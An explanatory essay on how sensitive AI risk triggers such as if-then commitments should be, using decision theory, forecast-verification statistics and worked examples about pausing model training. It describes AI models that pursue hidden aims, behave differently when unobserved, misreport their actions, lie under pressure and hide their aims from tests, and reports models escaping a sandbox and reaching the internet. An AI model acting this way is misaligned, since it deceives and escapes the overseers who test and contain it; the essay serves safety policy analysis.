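# How sensitive AI risk triggers should be when false alarms and missed warnings differ in cost

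## What a risk trigger is and the two ways it can fail

A risk trigger is a rule, set in advance by a company or government, that calls for a stated response once evidence of danger reaches a stated level. Flood agencies use such rules. In artificial intelligence the response tends to be expensive, because a developer may have to withhold a new model (the trained system behind a chatbot or coding assistant), guard it more closely, or pause its training. AI companies first published such policies in late 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, describes them as a key part of how developers now manage severe risks.

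Such a rule can fail by firing when there is no danger or by not firing when there is. Making it more sensitive reduces missed warnings but increases false alarms, so whoever writes the rule has to decide how many of one error to accept to avoid the other.

### If-then commitments

The usual account of risk triggers comes from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined the AI company Anthropic. It describes if-then commitments, which tie a dangerous capability to a set of protections. A developer whose model has the capability must already have the protections working, or hold the model back until it does. Karnofsky credits the term to another paper, and the idea dates back at least to 2023, when he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible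 Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to name the observations that would make further progress unsafe, to look for them regularly, and to be ready to pause.

Capability X is the tripwire. In Karnofsky's main example, it is the ability to coach a malicious amateur through building and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The amateur has no relevant expertise, but probably has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The coaching counts if it gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

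The response is set in advance, along with the tripwire. A developer whose model crosses the tripwire may release it only in settings where determined users reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

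The weakest part of the scheme is the test that determines whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal test would give one group of amateurs a laboratory and the model, give a control group only the laboratory, and see who ends up with a weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive, so most testing uses question sets that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. If a model passes those, he argues, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability and act accordingly.

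Developers can also build in a buffer by starting the response when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire. This is a sensible precaution, but some models that set off the early alarm will turn out not to have the capability.

Much of the political appeal of these commitments comes from the claim that people who disagree about AI can all agree to them. Painter (2025) argues in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that sceptics can accept them because, if dangerous capabilities are far off, the conditions never come true and the policy requires no intervention. METR made much the same argument in 2023, provided that the evaluations are accurate enough. A faulty test can trigger the response even when sceptics are right about the danger, or detect nothing and leave worried people unprotected when they are right. METR acknowledged that nobody could be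 sure of building tests that reliably catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms.

It is also unclear how firmly anyone can commit to a response in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped what many readers had taken to be a promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing *responsible scaling policy v3*, objected that a rule isn't binding if its author can rewrite it at any time. Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied that his earlier writing had always allowed for escape clauses and had looked to regulation for enforcement. When asking how sensitive a trigger should be, and so where to set its threshold, it is simplest to assume that the rule will be followed.

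### Capabilities, behaviour and incidents

Karnofsky's tripwires all concern what a model can do. Besides weapons advice for amateurs, his sketch lists help for state weapons programmes, far cheaper persuasion, two kinds of cyber capability, and the automation of AI research. A capability trigger has the advantage that it can fire before anyone has misused the model. It also fires whether or not anyone, including the model, would ever use the capability to do harm.

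Other triggers respond to signs of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intended. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades company policies, quotes one developer's rule that a system can be released only if its dishonesty rate on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, is below 50%. Many policies don't state a level at all, but under this one a model that lied in 45% of cases would pass. The review also criticises a clause under which a developer "may" shut a system down "if we determine" that it makes catastrophe much more likely. Such a clause states no level of evidence, so it leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

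A trigger can also be tied to an incident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites both the intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that the coming model Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. The pause looks more like a decision made under pressure than the result of an incident trigger, which would have specified the kind of incident and the response in advance.

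Incidents are hard to dispute, and developers may come to rely on them more. Painter expects that models will soon pass most tests anyone can devise, and that triggers may then have to depend on incident reports or on measures of how people use the systems. But an incident trigger works only after something has gone wrong, and for the worst dangers the first incident might already be the catastrophe.

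### Four outcomes, and who pays for them

Any trigger either fires or doesn't, and the danger is either present or absent, so there are four possible outcomes. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* lists them for flood warnings, and the same four apply to AI.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | **Hit.** The developer pays for the response; the public escapes harm if the response works. | **False alarm.** The developer pays for a response it did not need, users wait longer for a useful product, and those who gave the warning lose credibility. |
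| **Trigger does not fire** | **Miss.** The public bears the harm, including people who never used the system. | **Correct silence.** The developer pays only for the testing. |

A false alarm mostly harms the developer and its customers, though Karnofsky's sketch rightly includes the delayed benefits of AI among the harms, while a missed warning could harm anyone. A developer that sets its own trigger therefore has reason to make it less sensitive than the public would want, and later to interpret the evidence as showing that the trigger has not been met. Karnofsky (2026), in *responsible scaling policy v3*, describes this from inside Anthropic. Declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have obliged the company to slow down or pause alone, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not, though he does not think the company's decisions were unreasonable.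 GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for changing the policy.

The grid also makes alarms look easier to classify than they are. A flood warning can be checked against whether the river rises. If an AI trigger fires, the developer adds safeguards and nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked or the alarm may have been false. Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so nobody can yet say whether that alarm was correct or false.

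### False-alarm rate and false-alarm ratio

Two measures of false alarms have similar names but can have very different values. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe cases in which the trigger fires. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of all alarms that are false. A third measure, the *hit rate*, is the share of dangerous cases in which the trigger fires.

A set of tornado forecasts from 1884 shows how far apart the two can lie. In March of that year Sergeant John Finley began to issue forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research body, gives the results for 2,803 forecasts:

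| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley gave a false alarm in 72 of the 2,752 cases without a tornado, a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. But 72 of his 100 alarms were false, so his false-alarm ratio was 72%. Someone defending him would cite the lower figure, though people who had taken shelter after his false alarms would cite the higher one. He correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 55%. His overall accuracy of 96.6% is not a useful measure because, as a critic pointed out, never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

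The gap arises because tornadoes are rare. Write *p* for the share of cases in which the danger is present, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then

false-alarm ratio = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*]

In Finley's data *p* is 1.8%, so even a small error rate among the many quiet cases produces more false alarms than true ones. If tornadoes had struck in half of all cases, the same forecasting skill would have produced a false-alarm ratio of under 5%. The ratio therefore depends on how often tornadoes occur as well as on the forecaster's skill.

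Specialists mix the terms up too. Barnes and colleagues published a *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) because they had written "rate" where they meant "ratio". They then surveyed articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 that used the terms did not follow the accepted definitions. The National Weather Service warns against the same confusion in its *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics*.

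### Easy and hard worlds

How common the danger is in AI depends largely on how difficult alignment proves to be. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, including when the system is very capable and nobody is checking. In an *easy world*, ordinary training and correction achieve this even for advanced systems. In a *hard world* they don't, and a system may learn to behave well in tests while pursuing something else. These are two ends of a range, and nobody knows where we are on it. Karnofsky (2026) sees a real chance that researchers will come to understand the risk from misaligned systems very well, and a real chance that they will still understand it so little that they can only make an educated guess.

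Suppose a test has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in both worlds. By the formula above, nearly every alarm in the easy world is false because hardly any model there is dangerous, so the trigger looks like a waste of money. In the hard world, many of the alarms are true, and the serious failures are the dangerous models the test misses. A run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the test is bad, since it may only mean that danger has been rare so far.

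### The running example

A developer might test each new model for signs that it pursues hidden aims, such as behaving differently when it seems to be unobserved or misreporting its own actions. A positive result would pause that model's training for a month while researchers investigate. For comparison, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training work from 20 to 30 September 2026 after a model got onto the internet through a faulty setting.

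A positive result is a hit if the model has hidden aims, because the pause gives researchers a chance to find and correct them. If the model is harmless, a positive result is a false alarm, and the developer loses a month. A negative result is a miss if the model has hidden aims and a correct silence if it is harmless.

The evidence will rarely be a plain yes or no. Testers may see one odd answer, a dozen, or a pattern that two experienced people read differently, so the developer has to decide beforehand how much evidence counts as a positive result. A low threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also stops more of the harmless ones, and a high threshold does the reverse. Only a better test can reduce both errors. Weather forecasters have long accepted that the right threshold depends on how bad each error is. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where a missed event is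 so costly that deliberate over-forecasting may be justified, even with many false alarms. A month without training costs far more than a delayed flight, and missing a dangerous model could be incomparably worse than either.

At what strength of evidence, then, should the pause begin?

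## How the costs of the two errors set the threshold

The pause should begin once the danger is probable enough that pausing costs less, on average, than carrying on. That probability, the *action threshold*, depends on what the pause costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### The action threshold

Write *C* for the cost of the response, here a month without training. *L* is the loss if the danger is present and nobody responds, and *e* is the share of that loss that the response averts. Let *q* be the probability of danger in light of everything the developer knows, including the test result. The expected costs are then

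- with the response: *C* + *q*(1 − *e*)*L*
- without it: *qL*

Responding costs less whenever *C* is smaller than *qeL*, so the developer should pause when

*q* > *C*/(*eL*)

Suppose a missed danger would do 100 times as much harm as a month's pause, and the pause would prevent all of that harm. The threshold for pausing is then a 1% chance of danger. A developer that waits until danger is more likely than not is acting as if missing it were only twice as harmful as pausing.

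Meteorologists have used this rule, with *e* set to 1, for about a century. *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* traces the ratio of protection cost to "risked value" back to Ångström's 1919 and 1922 papers. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that protecting whenever the probability exceeds *C*/*L* gives the best results over many decisions.

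The ratio *C*/*L* is often low in ordinary business. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, collects published estimates: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft carries, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. People in these trades do best to act once the chance of a loss reaches a threshold between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8, depending on the trade, even though none of them is guarding against a catastrophe.

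Other fields start from the costs of the two errors and put the threshold at

*C*<sub>FA</sub>/(*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>)

where *C*<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of a miss. The two formulas agree if the cost of an error means what it adds to the cost of the right decision. A false alarm adds *C*, because the right decision would have cost nothing. A miss costs *L*, but the right decision would still have cost *C* plus whatever harm the response failed to avert, so the miss adds only *eL* − *C*. The two error costs sum to *eL*, and the threshold is *C*/(*eL*) again. In terms of the loss ratio *R*, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, it is 1/(1 + *R*).

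Villagers guarding a flock from wolves can accept up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf if losing the flock costs 100 times as much as running out to the field, and running out always saves the sheep. The false alarms and the real one add up to 100 trips, which together cost as much as the flock. The loss ratio is 99 rather than 100 because one of those trips is the response to the real wolf.

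*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns costs to the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, so responding costs $60, the loss is $600, and *C*/*L* is 0.1. The boy should therefore have cried wolf whenever he thought a wolf was at least 10% likely, even though up to 90% of his alarms could then have been false. The villagers stopped responding once about two-thirds of them had been. How far real audiences behave the same way is an empirical question, but if they do, the best threshold will be higher than *C*/*L*.

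It also matters whose costs go into the formula, and a trigger written to protect the public should use the public's. A shepherd might stand to lose 100 times what a warning costs him, while his neighbours stand to lose only ten times what it costs them to come. After 19 false alarms, he would still have good reason to raise another, but his neighbours would have good reason to stay at home. With AI, the gap is likely to run the other way, with the developer less ready to act than the public. If a catastrophe would cost a developer ten times as much as a pause, but would cost the public a thousand times as much as a pause, the developer's threshold for pausing is a 10% chance of catastrophe and the public's is 0.1%, assuming that the pause works.

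### From a probability to a test result

Developers observe test results rather than *q*, so they need to know how strong a result must be to raise the probability of danger above the threshold.

The calculation is easier in odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is from a dangerous model than from a safe one. The action threshold, expressed in odds, is 1 to *R*. If *p* is the probability of danger before the test, the trigger should therefore fire when

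likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *R*

The required likelihood ratio is the prior odds of safety divided by the loss ratio. If 5% of models are dangerous, the odds of safety are 19 to 1. When the two errors are equally bad, a test result should trigger a pause only if it is at least 19 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to 0.19.

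This rule comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of radio and radar engineering. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a fluctuating voltage and has to decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. According to a later summary of their work in *Theory of signal detectability*, the best detector computes the likelihood ratio.

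Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, includes the costs of the errors in the rule and applies it to airport baggage screeners. Bombs are very rare, which is a reason to demand strong evidence before opening a suitcase, but missing one would be so disastrous that even weak evidence can justify a search. The formula determines how much weight each consideration gets. Landy also cites evidence that people choose their cut-off badly when the probability of the event is far from 50%. That favours calculating the cut-off before the test rather than leaving it to whoever reads the results.

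Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same rule to work out how reassuring a clean test result must be before a developer may release a model. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, it should require a result 100 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the regulator instead starts from a 5% chance of danger, the result needs to be only about five times as probable from a safe model.

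In that last case, the burden of proof has shifted to the developer. The probability of danger before any test is 5%, already above the threshold of about 1%, so the developer should pause unless the test result brings the probability below the threshold. With equal costs, the threshold is 50%, and the developer should carry on unless the result pushes the probability above it. The default changes from carrying on to pausing at a loss ratio of 19, where the threshold is 5%. People who disagree over whether a developer must prove safety or its critics must prove danger may therefore be disagreeing about *p* and *R*, and it would be more useful for them to debate those values directly.

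Setting a threshold from the costs of the two errors doesn't work if the developer mistakes a score for a probability. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested AI filters that block harmful requests, flag unsafe behaviour or discard irrelevant documents. The filters return scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities. Simple ways of choosing a cut-off, such as taking those scores at face value, exceeded the permitted risk in roughly half of the settings. A method that checked each cut-off statistically against labelled examples exceeded it in 7.8% of them. That method needs labelled examples, which are plentiful for abusive messages but scarce for models with hidden aims.

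### What a well-set trigger does

Suppose the test for hidden aims gives every model a single score. Harmless models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, and in both groups the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Again, 5% of models are dangerous. Landy's formula for the best cut-off then becomes

cut-off = 1 + ½ ln(19/*R*)

and the normal distribution gives the rest.

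| Loss ratio | Cut-off score | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 10 | 1.32 | 75% | 9% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 97% | 43% | 89% |
| 1,000 | −0.98 | 99.9% | 84% | 94% |

Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. At a loss ratio of 1, the trigger fires about 22 times, catching 16 of the dangerous models and missing 34. This is the right setting if missing a dangerous model is no worse than wasting a month. At a loss ratio of 100, the trigger fires about 459 times, catching 48 of the dangerous models and stopping 411 harmless ones.

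If each false alarm costs one unit and each miss costs 100, the sensitive trigger costs about 580 units in total, even with those 411 false alarms. The cautious cut-off of 2.47 would cost about 3,400, nearly all of it from misses. Pausing every model without testing would cost 950, about 370 more than using the sensitive trigger.

A well-set trigger for a rare catastrophe is therefore wrong most of the times it fires. In this example, 89% of alarms are false, even though the developer has a fairly good test and has set the cut-off correctly. A critic who calls the trigger bad because of that figure would need to show that the costs or the prior were wrong, or that a better test was available.

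Biologists call the same pattern the smoke detector principle. Nesse (2018) uses it to explain why bodies so often respond with pain, vomiting or anxiety when there is nothing to fear. These responses usually do little harm compared with failing to respond to a real danger, so a well-regulated body will produce many false alarms. A month's pause at an AI company is expensive, but the argument still holds if the harm from pausing is small compared with the loss from a missed warning.

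With a loss ratio of 100, a model that scores just above the cut-off sets off the same alarm as a model that scores 3, but the first has about a 1% chance of being dangerous and the second has a 74% chance. The false-alarm ratio averages over weak and strong alarms, so it is usually lower than the threshold alone would suggest. Roulston and Smith give a case in which forecasts of every probability are equally common. A threshold of 10% then produces 45% false alarms, half the maximum of 90%.

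Even with a much better test, most alarms would be false. If the average scores of dangerous and harmless models were three standard deviations apart instead of two, the best trigger at a loss ratio of 100 would catch 98% of dangerous models and flag 17% of harmless ones, but about 77% of its alarms would be false. All these figures depend on the assumption that 5% of models are dangerous, and nobody can measure that share while the difficulty of alignment remains unsettled.

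### When the response may fail

A month's investigation may miss a model's hidden aims. If the loss is 100 times the cost of the pause, but the pause averts only a tenth of that loss, the threshold rises from 1% to 10% and the loss ratio falls to 9. At that ratio, the table suggests roughly that the best trigger catches about three-quarters of the dangerous models instead of nearly all of them. If the pause averts less than a hundredth of the loss, the developer should not pause, even if the danger is certain.

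The objection is right that a trigger attached to a useless response should be insensitive, but the developer has a good deal of control over *e*. It can prepare the investigation in advance, keep the staff and tools ready, and decide what would count as a fix. A developer that does none of this could argue truthfully that its pauses achieve little and that its trigger should rarely fire. It would do better to improve the response, or to choose another that averts more harm for the same money. A rule-maker should therefore ask for evidence about the response as well as the test.

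### When one loss is enough

The formula minimises average cost over many decisions, but one bad enough outcome may prevent a developer from making that many. Richardson acknowledges that the basic model assumes people can express every consequence as a number and care only about the long-run average. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome should act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*.

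Carter examined a strategy of this kind for operators with little capital, who might not survive a run of losses. They take a pessimistic view of the uncertainty in each forecast, so they protect themselves more often. For forecasts of cloud height at Seattle, this caution raised expenses from 10.3% to 11.2% of the losses that protection could have prevented. That increase was small, but it might not be for AI.

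The rule breaks down when a loss is treated as infinite. As *L* grows, the threshold *C*/(*eL*) shrinks, and it is zero for someone who regards human extinction as an infinite loss. No model is certain to be safe, so every model then triggers a pause and testing has no purpose. Carter makes the same point about weather, noting that nobody needs a forecast when *C*/*L* is zero, because protecting is always the right choice. Messoudi and Mansar describe a small practical version, a filter that always takes the cautious action and so blocks every request, harmless or dangerous.

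One could reply that the loss is enormous but finite. This keeps the threshold above zero but helps little in practice. With the test in the worked example and a loss ratio of a million, the cut-off would be about −4.4, and fewer than one harmless model in 100,000 would pass.

A more useful reply is that if every test leads to a pause, *C* rises from the cost of a month's delay to the cost of stopping development altogether, including all the benefits that people would go without. A permanent halt may still be the right policy, but someone who believes that the loss is unbounded should argue for it openly rather than present it as a trigger that happens to fire every time. Even this larger *C* cannot outweigh an infinite *L*, however. The reply that restores a threshold above zero is that the response can also lead to catastrophe.

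### When the response is itself dangerous

If a careful developer pauses, a less careful rival may take the lead. Let *r* be the extra probability of catastrophe that the pause itself creates, and suppose that this catastrophe would be as bad as the one the developer hopes to prevent. The pause now has an additional expected cost of *rL*, and the threshold becomes

*q* > (*C*/*L* + *r*)/*e*

Suppose the pause would avert half the loss (*e* = 0.5) and *C*/*L* is 1%. Without a rival, the threshold is 2%. If pausing lets a rival add half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe (*r* = 0.5%), the threshold rises to 3%. As *L* grows without limit, *C*/*L* approaches zero, but the threshold falls only to *r*/*e*, here 1%. Anyone who gives infinite weight to extinction must give the same weight to extinction caused by the rival, so the decision depends only on which choice makes extinction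 less likely.

A rival can also weaken the case for pausing without adding any new danger. If both companies use similar methods, the rival's model may well have hidden aims whenever the developer's does. Pausing would then leave part of the original danger in place, which lowers *e*. Suppose the pause would otherwise avert half the loss, but there is a 30% chance that the rival releases an equally dangerous system anyway. The pause then averts only 35% of the loss, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 2.9%.

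This does not mean that a developer with rivals should ignore alarms. A month's delay may matter little to a company with a long lead, and an agreement that also binds the rival would reduce *r*. Some responses, such as guarding the model's weights more closely, carry hardly any such risk. Where the risk is real, the developer should estimate *r* and build it into the threshold when it writes the rule, because after an alarm it might use the risk as an excuse to dismiss the warning.

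## Setting one trigger for both easy and hard worlds

A developer has to write its trigger before anyone knows how hard alignment is. Difficulty affects the share of models that are dangerous, but also how much harm a missed danger does and how informative a test result is. Because of these other effects, the developer can't just put its best guess for the share into the formula, and a trigger that suits an easy world can be badly wrong for a hard one.

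### What changes with difficulty

The prior probability of danger is low in an easy world and much higher in a hard one, where ordinary training often produces a model with goals its developers did not intend.

The loss from a missed warning is also larger in a hard world. A developer that overlooks a fault in an easy world can usually retrain the model afterwards, but in a hard world the retraining may fail, or a capable system may work against it. The loss also grows as systems improve. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that the damage from a new technology rises with its productivity, because misuse and existential threats would be worse with more capable systems.

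Tests also become less informative, because a system that hides its aims behaves well when it suspects a test, so dangerous models score more like harmless ones. In the earlier example, harmless models scored 0 on average and dangerous ones 2, and the best cut-off for a loss ratio of 100 caught 97% of the dangerous models. If hiding lowers their average score to 1, the same cut-off catches only 80%. The developer can recalculate the cut-off for the weaker test, but the new one stops 88% of harmless models. If both errors were equally harmful, the best cut-off for the weaker test would catch fewer than 1% of dangerous models. As a test gets worse, the best trigger moves closer to always pausing or never pausing, depending on the prior and the losses from each error.

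### One danger, two triggers

Suppose a developer plans to test many models over some period. In an easy world none of them is dangerous, and in a hard world one is. A sensitive trigger would give 5 false alarms in either world and have a 90% chance of catching the dangerous model. An insensitive trigger would give 0.5 false alarms on average and have a 50% chance of catching it. Each false alarm costs 1, and missing the dangerous model costs 200.

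| Expected cost | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive trigger** | 5 | 5 + 10% × 200 = 25 |
| **Insensitive trigger** | 0.5 | 0.5 + 50% × 200 = 100.5 |

The sensitive trigger costs ten times as much as the insensitive one in the easy world but a quarter as much in the hard world, so its record in one world is weak evidence of its value in the other.

Write *P* for the probability of the hard world. Choosing the sensitive trigger adds 4.5 false alarms in either world. In the hard world it also raises the chance of catching the danger by 40 percentage points, which is worth 80. The sensitive trigger is therefore better when

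80*P* > 4.5, or *P* > 5.6%

A developer that is 90% sure alignment is easy should still choose the sensitive trigger, because its expected loss is 7, against 10.5 for the insensitive one. The developer should also expect to look foolish, since there is a 90% chance that it will pause five times and find nothing.

The break-even depends on how many more dangers the sensitive trigger catches. If models hid their aims, the sensitive trigger's hit rate might fall from 90% to 40% and the less sensitive one's from 50% to 20%. The gap between them would halve, and the break-even would double to about 11%. The sensitive trigger would then miss 60% of dangers, so a better test would help far more than a lower threshold.

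### If pauses cost more

If a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs *M*, the break-even probability is 4.5*c*/(0.4*M*). With *M* fixed at 200, this probability rises by about 5.6 percentage points for each unit increase in *c*, the cost of an unnecessary pause.

| Cost of one false alarm | The sensitive trigger is better if *P* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 28% |
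| 10 | 56% |

Above a cost of about 18, the insensitive trigger is better even if the hard world is certain, because the sensitive trigger's extra false alarms cost more than its extra protection is worth. So two people who agree on how hard alignment is can still disagree about the trigger if one thinks a pause costs ten times as much as the other thinks it does.

### Minimax regret

Nobody can measure *P*, so a rule-maker might prefer a method that doesn't need it. The best-known is *minimax regret*, which means picking the option whose worst regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the best choice for the world that turns out to be real. In the example, the sensitive trigger's worst regret is 4.5, in the easy world, and the insensitive trigger's is 75.5, in the hard world, so a rule-maker using this method would choose the sensitive trigger.

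Minimax regret still relies implicitly on a probability. With two triggers and two worlds, it always gives the same answer as minimising expected cost with *P* at 50%. Suppose each false alarm costs 5. The worst regrets are then 22.5 for the sensitive trigger and 57.5 for the insensitive one, so the sensitive trigger is still the minimax-regret choice. But for someone who gives the hard world a 10% chance, the expected cost is 27 with the sensitive trigger and only 12.5 with the insensitive one.

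The problem grows as a miss becomes more costly. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 2,000, and the developer could also pause every model, which would catch every danger but cost 20 in false alarms. Pausing every model has a worst regret of 19.5, against 185 for the sensitive trigger, so minimax regret favours it however unlikely the hard world is. Expected cost favours it only when *P* is above 7.5%. Regret shows how much an overconfident estimate of *P* could cost, but it is a poor way to set the trigger.

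### How expensive a pause could be

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the boldest case that delay is harmful. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that success would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching at once increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

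That figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, whereas a month's pause only delays the launch. Bostrom's timing model is more relevant because it allows developers to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In that model, 1 in 40 people die each year, or about 0.2% a month, until the launch. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

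This makes extinction roughly 500 times as bad as a month's delay, compared with 200 times in the two-trigger example. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasons for hurrying and treats a miss as extinction should therefore choose the sensitive trigger once *P* exceeds about 2.3%. That assumes a true alarm averts the whole catastrophe. If an alarm averts only a tenth of it, the break-even value of *P* rises to about 23%.

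In his model, the best length of wait also depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives a wait of about two and a half years if research halves the risk each year, and no wait if research cuts it by only 5% a year.

A pause would also delay the benefits of faster economic growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a common assumption, unlimited income would add only as much to wellbeing as halving today's income would take away. People who are already comfortable would then have little reason to risk their lives for growth, but the acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer.

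Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. A coding error affected the original results for the best length of pause. After the code was corrected in August 2025, the results showed that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

A trigger can also slow work without ever firing if investors and researchers cannot tell when it would fire. Gans (2024), an economist who favours faster adoption, cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. A clearly written trigger should slow work less than a vague one.

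For the developer, the greatest harm may be losing ground to rivals. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, points out that a company one year behind stays about one year behind while progress is steady. But if AI systems start to speed up AI research, the first company to reach that stage could gain a lead of many years. A developer that lost a month just before then might never be able to make it up.

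The rival, though, gains much of what the pausing company loses. The public is worse off mainly if the rival is less careful, or if the winner gains too much power. If a false alarm means a loss of 10 for the developer and 1 for the public, the developer would want the sensitive trigger only when *P* is above 56%, while the public would want it whenever *P* is above 5.6%.

### How large the loss could be

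Bostrom's calculation includes only people alive today. If future generations count too, the loss from extinction includes everything they would have had and could be thousands of times larger. He notes that he found in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on this view if they reduce the risk of extinction. If *M* rises a thousandfold, the break-even in the two-trigger example falls to about 0.006%. The losses from pausing then hardly matter, and the serious objection to a sensitive trigger is that pauses may fail or create new dangers.

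Even on this view, the acceptable risk is above zero, because humanity faces other threats while it waits and advanced AI might reduce them. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, which is a reason not to let those who expect to benefit soonest set the trigger.

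### Learning by waiting or by using

A developer that knew which world it was in could choose the right trigger. At the 5.6% break-even point, either trigger has an expected cost of 6.1. Knowing the world beforehand would reduce this to 1.9, so the knowledge is worth about as much as avoiding four false alarms. Economists disagree about whether society should slow down to gain this knowledge.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, society learns about the risks of a technology over time. Holding back limits the damage while that knowledge improves, so adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all the damage will adopt it too quickly. A rule that treats every sector alike helps, but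 usually doesn't fully correct this.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn about harms only from real use, so delaying adoption also delays learning. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without releasing the technology.

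Gans's argument is convincing for harms like these, which tend to appear gradually and leave time to respond, but it is much weaker for hidden aims. A system that conceals its aims would behave well in ordinary use, so months of trouble-free service would reveal little, and the first clear evidence might be an irreversible catastrophe. But waiting is not enough unless researchers use the time well, and some of their work may require access to the system they are worried about.

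In Bostrom's later models, the best plan is often a compromise in which developers build a highly capable system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. The models assume that safety research goes fastest at that stage, because researchers can study the system itself. The plan depends on their being able to do so safely, which a developer in a hard world cannot take for granted.

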